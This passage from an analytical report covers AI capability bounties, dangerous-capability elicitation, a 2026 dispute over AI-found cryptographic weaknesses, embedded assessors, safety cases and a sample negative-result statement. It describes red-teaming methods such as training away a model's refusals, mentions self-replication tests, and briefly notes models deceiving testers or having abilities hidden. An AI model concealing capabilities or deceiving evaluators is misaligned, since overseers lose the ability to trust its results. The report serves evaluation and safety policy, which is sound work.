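The early results were discouraging. In 2022 OpenAI held a contest for feedback on ChatGPT's problematic outputs, received 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher thought none of the entries taught OpenAI much, and mainly blamed how the company set up the contest. AI bounties may also attract fewer people than bug bounties. At one participant per $50, Palisade's $7,500 would have drawn about 150 people, but only five outside teams entered.

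### Paying for success or for effort

Rethink Priorities' preferred design would have an independent group publish a list of dangerous capabilities that professional testers had failed to find in a model, then pay anyone who demonstrated one. Prizes would range from $1,000 to $1 million. A trial would cost about $500,000 and take four months of staff time. Rethink Priorities expected nobody to win the largest prizes.

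An unclaimed prize of that kind would be hard to interpret. Suppose an attempt costs $20,000 and has a 10% chance of success if the capability is latent. By the threshold in the contest model, *c*/(*rw*), a $1 million prize is worth pursuing only for people who think there is at least a 20% chance that the capability is latent. Attracting people who put the chance at 5% would take a $4 million prize. Yet a government may most want to rule out capabilities that experts think are unlikely but that would be catastrophic. A prize for demonstrating one of them could go unclaimed for decades, like the prize for picking the lock in Bramah's window, because almost nobody thought it worth trying.

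Paying people for their time avoids this problem. At the AI Security Institute's rates, £1 million would buy 5,000 to 10,000 hours of work, even from people who doubted they would succeed. If they all failed, the sponsor would know how much effort had gone into the search. But the sponsor would have to know whom to hire, and nobody would have thought to hire a crystallographer for the toxicology problem on InnoCentive. Prizes are therefore better for finding unexpected abilities, while paid work is better for supporting a claim that a model lacks an ability.

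Sponsors could learn more from an unclaimed prize by mixing in goals that they already know a model can reach. ARC Evals, the group that became METR, told Rethink Priorities that it had examples of things that existing models could do but that were difficult to demonstrate. Suppose entrants reach 8 of 10 such goals, and would be about as likely to demonstrate the real target capability if the model had it. If they fail to demonstrate it, the chance that the model has it falls from 0.30 to about 0.08. If they reach only 2 of the 10, the chance falls only to about 0.26.

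### How a bounty could do harm

A prize for demonstrating a dangerous capability pays people to get better at eliciting it. Contestants keep their skills and software when the contest ends, and the losing teams can publish their methods even if the rules keep the winner's secret. When Greenblatt found a better way to solve ARC puzzles, other people were improving on it within months. That helped puzzle research, but similar progress would be a disaster if the goal were to create a pathogen. For the same reason, sharing a technique for eliciting more dangerous behavior is riskier than sharing a test result.

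Attackers could benefit from knowing that a demonstration succeeded, even without learning the method. In the earlier contest example, nobody tried for a $1 million prize because potential entrants doubted that the goal was feasible. News of a success would have removed that doubt. A published list of targets would also help attackers by showing which abilities experts think may be close.

Bounty hunters could also cause harm by accident. ARC Evals tested in a virtual environment whether GPT-4 could copy itself, and a less careful person might try the same thing on the open internet. Checking some entries would be dangerous too. A computer can confirm that an agent has captured a flag, but a judge would have to follow instructions for making a pathogen to confirm that they work.

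Rethink Priorities expected AI bounties to be less successful than bug bounties, partly because problems with AI models are harder to fix. Software companies can often fix a flaw soon after paying for a report of it. An AI company can block a dangerous use of a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model whose weights are public. Secrecy rules could also leave the public with fewer warnings, because people who would have posted their findings online might instead sell them to a company that keeps them private.

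Alex Rice, HackerOne's chief technology officer at the time of the study, argued that well-resourced people with bad intentions would probably discover a dangerous use anyway, so a bounty mainly makes it more likely that well-meaning people find it first. His argument is persuasive for hacking, since criminals and intelligence agencies are already looking and defenders can act on a warning. It is much less persuasive for biology, where part of the worry is about novices who could never find the method themselves.

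The study recommended trials but noted that bounties might not remain worthwhile as AI advanced. It suggested reviewing the risks every year and stopping if they grew too large. It was written in the first half of 2023, when GPT-4 was new, so its cautious support may not apply to the far more capable models of 2026.

### The dispute over AI and cryptography

AI companies faced a similar choice about cryptography in 2026, although no prize was involved. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both.

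Later discoveries were more serious. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new US standards for quantum-resistant cryptography. The companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods.

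The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, reportedly wanted more than that. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carried a Reuters report, based on two anonymous sources, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive work and a first look at significant findings. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, also reports the request but says it is unclear whether all the companies complied. The companies' joint statement does not mention a pause.

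The day before that statement, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing such research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She supports closer coordination with security agencies and care in disclosing discoveries that threaten systems in use. But she doubts that anyone can keep mathematical discoveries within one country or a few labs, and thinks that confidence in a cipher should come from its having survived serious attacks. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in public trust in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her argument with approval.

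OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, nevertheless said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how this work happens and who sees the results. The security expert Christopher Soghoian said "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and predicted that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would carry on.

The dispute is about whether the companies should keep looking for attacks; hardly anyone wants them to publish working ones at once. A pause helps if it delays attackers more than defenders, and defenders need time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years early, and most organizations will probably take longer. According to VandeHei, officials also feared that China could steal the labs' work, in which case further research might help attackers directly. But one of Reuters' sources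 said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If so, a pause of a few months would use up most of the lead, and defenders would learn less about which systems to replace first.

VandeHei also reports that the companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If they are right, a leading lab could plausibly afford to break it, and the government has asked the people most able to demonstrate this not to try. While the pause lasts, the lack of a demonstration is not evidence that the encryption is safe.

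Even a warning without details lets attackers know there is a weakness to find. This happened on December 2, when the NSA and technology companies announced that one or more important protocols were weaker than people had believed. Geo News reports that the price of bitcoin fell sharply and that Google and Mozilla sped up their move to stronger encryption.

### Between an open prize and secrecy

How public a reward should be depends largely on how quickly defenders can use the result. They can often repair a software flaw within weeks, but replacing encryption takes months or years, and for some pathogens there may be no good defense at all. An open bounty is therefore easiest to justify for hacking. For slower or harder problems, a sponsor can keep only some of what makes a prize effective:

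| Design | Can strangers take part? | Does success pay? | Can the method stay private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open bounty | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Vetted contest | Only after screening | Yes | Mostly |
| Open contest on harmless tasks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Assessors inside the company | No | No | Mostly |

Rethink Priorities outlined a contest for about 20 people, who would have to pass a skills test and a background check and sign a confidentiality agreement before spending a week testing a company's private model. With prizes of up to $100,000, the contest would cost about $260,000 plus several months of staff time. The US Defense Department had used similar vetting when it invited hackers to test its internal servers.

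A small, well-chosen group can do better than a crowd. In the earlier example of a milestone two standard deviations above the average score, 100 ordinary teams had a 90% chance of success, and 20 would have 37%. But if screening selected teams that were one standard deviation better on average, 20 of them would have a 97% chance. Screening relies on records of past work, however, so it may reject people whose useful expertise comes from an unexpected field.

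The organizers could keep the contest open by using harmless tasks. For example, a sponsor could pay whoever built the AI assistant that got the most beginners through the five tasks in the novice laboratory trial. Entrants would then make a serious effort to get better performance out of the models, which that trial lacked. However, a harmless task is useful to evaluators only if success on it predicts success at something dangerous. The better it predicts, the more the winning assistant would help an attacker, so the organizers might still have to keep the best entries private.

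The most private option is to bring outside assessors into the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company. Each group has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

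Assessors inside a company can see things about a model and its testing that a bounty hunter never would. But finding a hidden ability earns them nothing extra except a better reputation, and they may not want to damage the relationship that gives them access. METR works at both companies, so a blind spot in its methods could affect both. A company could restore some of a prize's incentive by funding a bonus for assessors who beat the company's own test scores, ideally with a third party deciding who gets paid.

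### What to report when there is no contest

A company that holds no contest can still report how hard it looked for dangerous capabilities. The number of testers means little unless readers also know how skilled the testers were and whether they worked separately, because thirty people using one harness are all limited by its weaknesses. The company should list hours spent on elicitation separately from hours spent running the test, which made up nearly all the hours in the novice trial.

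The report should also give the cost of computing, the number of attempts per task and the token limit. It should show scores at several token limits, so that readers can see whether performance was still rising when the test stopped. If the testers trained the model, the report should describe the training method, the number and quality of the examples, and whether the training removed the model's refusals. Refusals can hide a model's knowledge, as they did with gpt-oss.

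Finally, the company needs a safety margin to allow for what its testers missed. Better harnesses and tools added 52 percentage points on both InterCode-CTF and the harder CyberSecEval 2 tasks, so a quick test can hardly support a negative finding. But none of the additional methods that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss's hacking added more than four points, so a margin of 10 or 15 points might be reasonable after a thorough search. That estimate is based on very few cases, and testers are more likely to publish large gains than small ones.

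### Arguments from inability

Developers use negative findings as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes several kinds of argument. The simplest is an inability argument, which holds that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if someone tried to make it.

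*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough at hacking to be dangerous. The developer first lists the ways the model could help an attacker, then chooses test tasks to represent each one, decides how to run the tests and uses the results to support the argument.

An inability argument is strongest when each task is a step that an attacker could not avoid and is easier than the real attack. If an attacker could get around the step, the model's failure at it shows very little. The developer also has to show that the model performed as well as it could. The argument can go out of date quickly, as the findings on Kimi K3's hacking did within about three months. A developer that cannot make a convincing inability argument has to rely on safeguards, as Anthropic does to prevent its models from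 helping with existing biological weapons.

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets elicitation standards for the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers. They must at least match the elicitation that relevant attackers could manage and the tools and harnesses that the model is likely to have in normal use. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

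The Code also requires companies to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and this margin should cover under-elicitation, among other things. Matching attackers is a demanding standard for a model with public weights, because attackers can retrain it. But the Code does not specify a minimum number of hours or the size of the margin, so two companies could both claim to comply after doing very different amounts of work.

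### A model statement

A full report of a negative result can still be short. For an imaginary model, it might read:

> Model X solved 4 of 40 harmless planning tasks (10%) in the best setup that testers found. Each task represents a step that an attacker would need to complete to make a known pathogen. Before testing, the company set the danger level at 50%. Three teams, two of them from outside the company, worked separately and spent 1,500 hours on elicitation: 700 on harnesses and tools, 300 on prompts and 500 on training. They removed the model's refusals, trained it on 2,000 expert answers and then used reinforcement learning, at a total computing cost of $400,000. The model had ten attempts at each task, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and one success was enough. Raising the limit from 10 million tokens had added two solved tasks, or 5 points. The teams also recovered 8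 of 10 abilities that a fourth team had hidden in copies of the model. With only 40 tasks, the true success rate could be as high as 23%. An attacker who used 100 times as many tokens might add 10 points, and methods that the teams missed might add 12, which is the most that any outsider has gained on the company's last three models. Together these come to 45%, so the company treats the model as below the danger level until June 30, or until somebody solves 10 of the tasks. It will pay $100,000 to the first vetted team that does so.

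The 23% is the top of a standard 95% confidence interval for 4 successes in 40, and it is valid only if the tasks are a fair sample of the steps an attacker would face. More tasks would narrow the interval. With 16 successes in 160, the top would be about 16%.

The allowance for missed methods is harder to defend because it relies on three earlier models, and a new technique could easily add more than 12 points. The conclusion also depends on the attacker's budget, since another tenfold increase in tokens would bring the total to 50%. But the company has stated these assumptions, so a critic can replace any of them and check whether the conclusion still holds.
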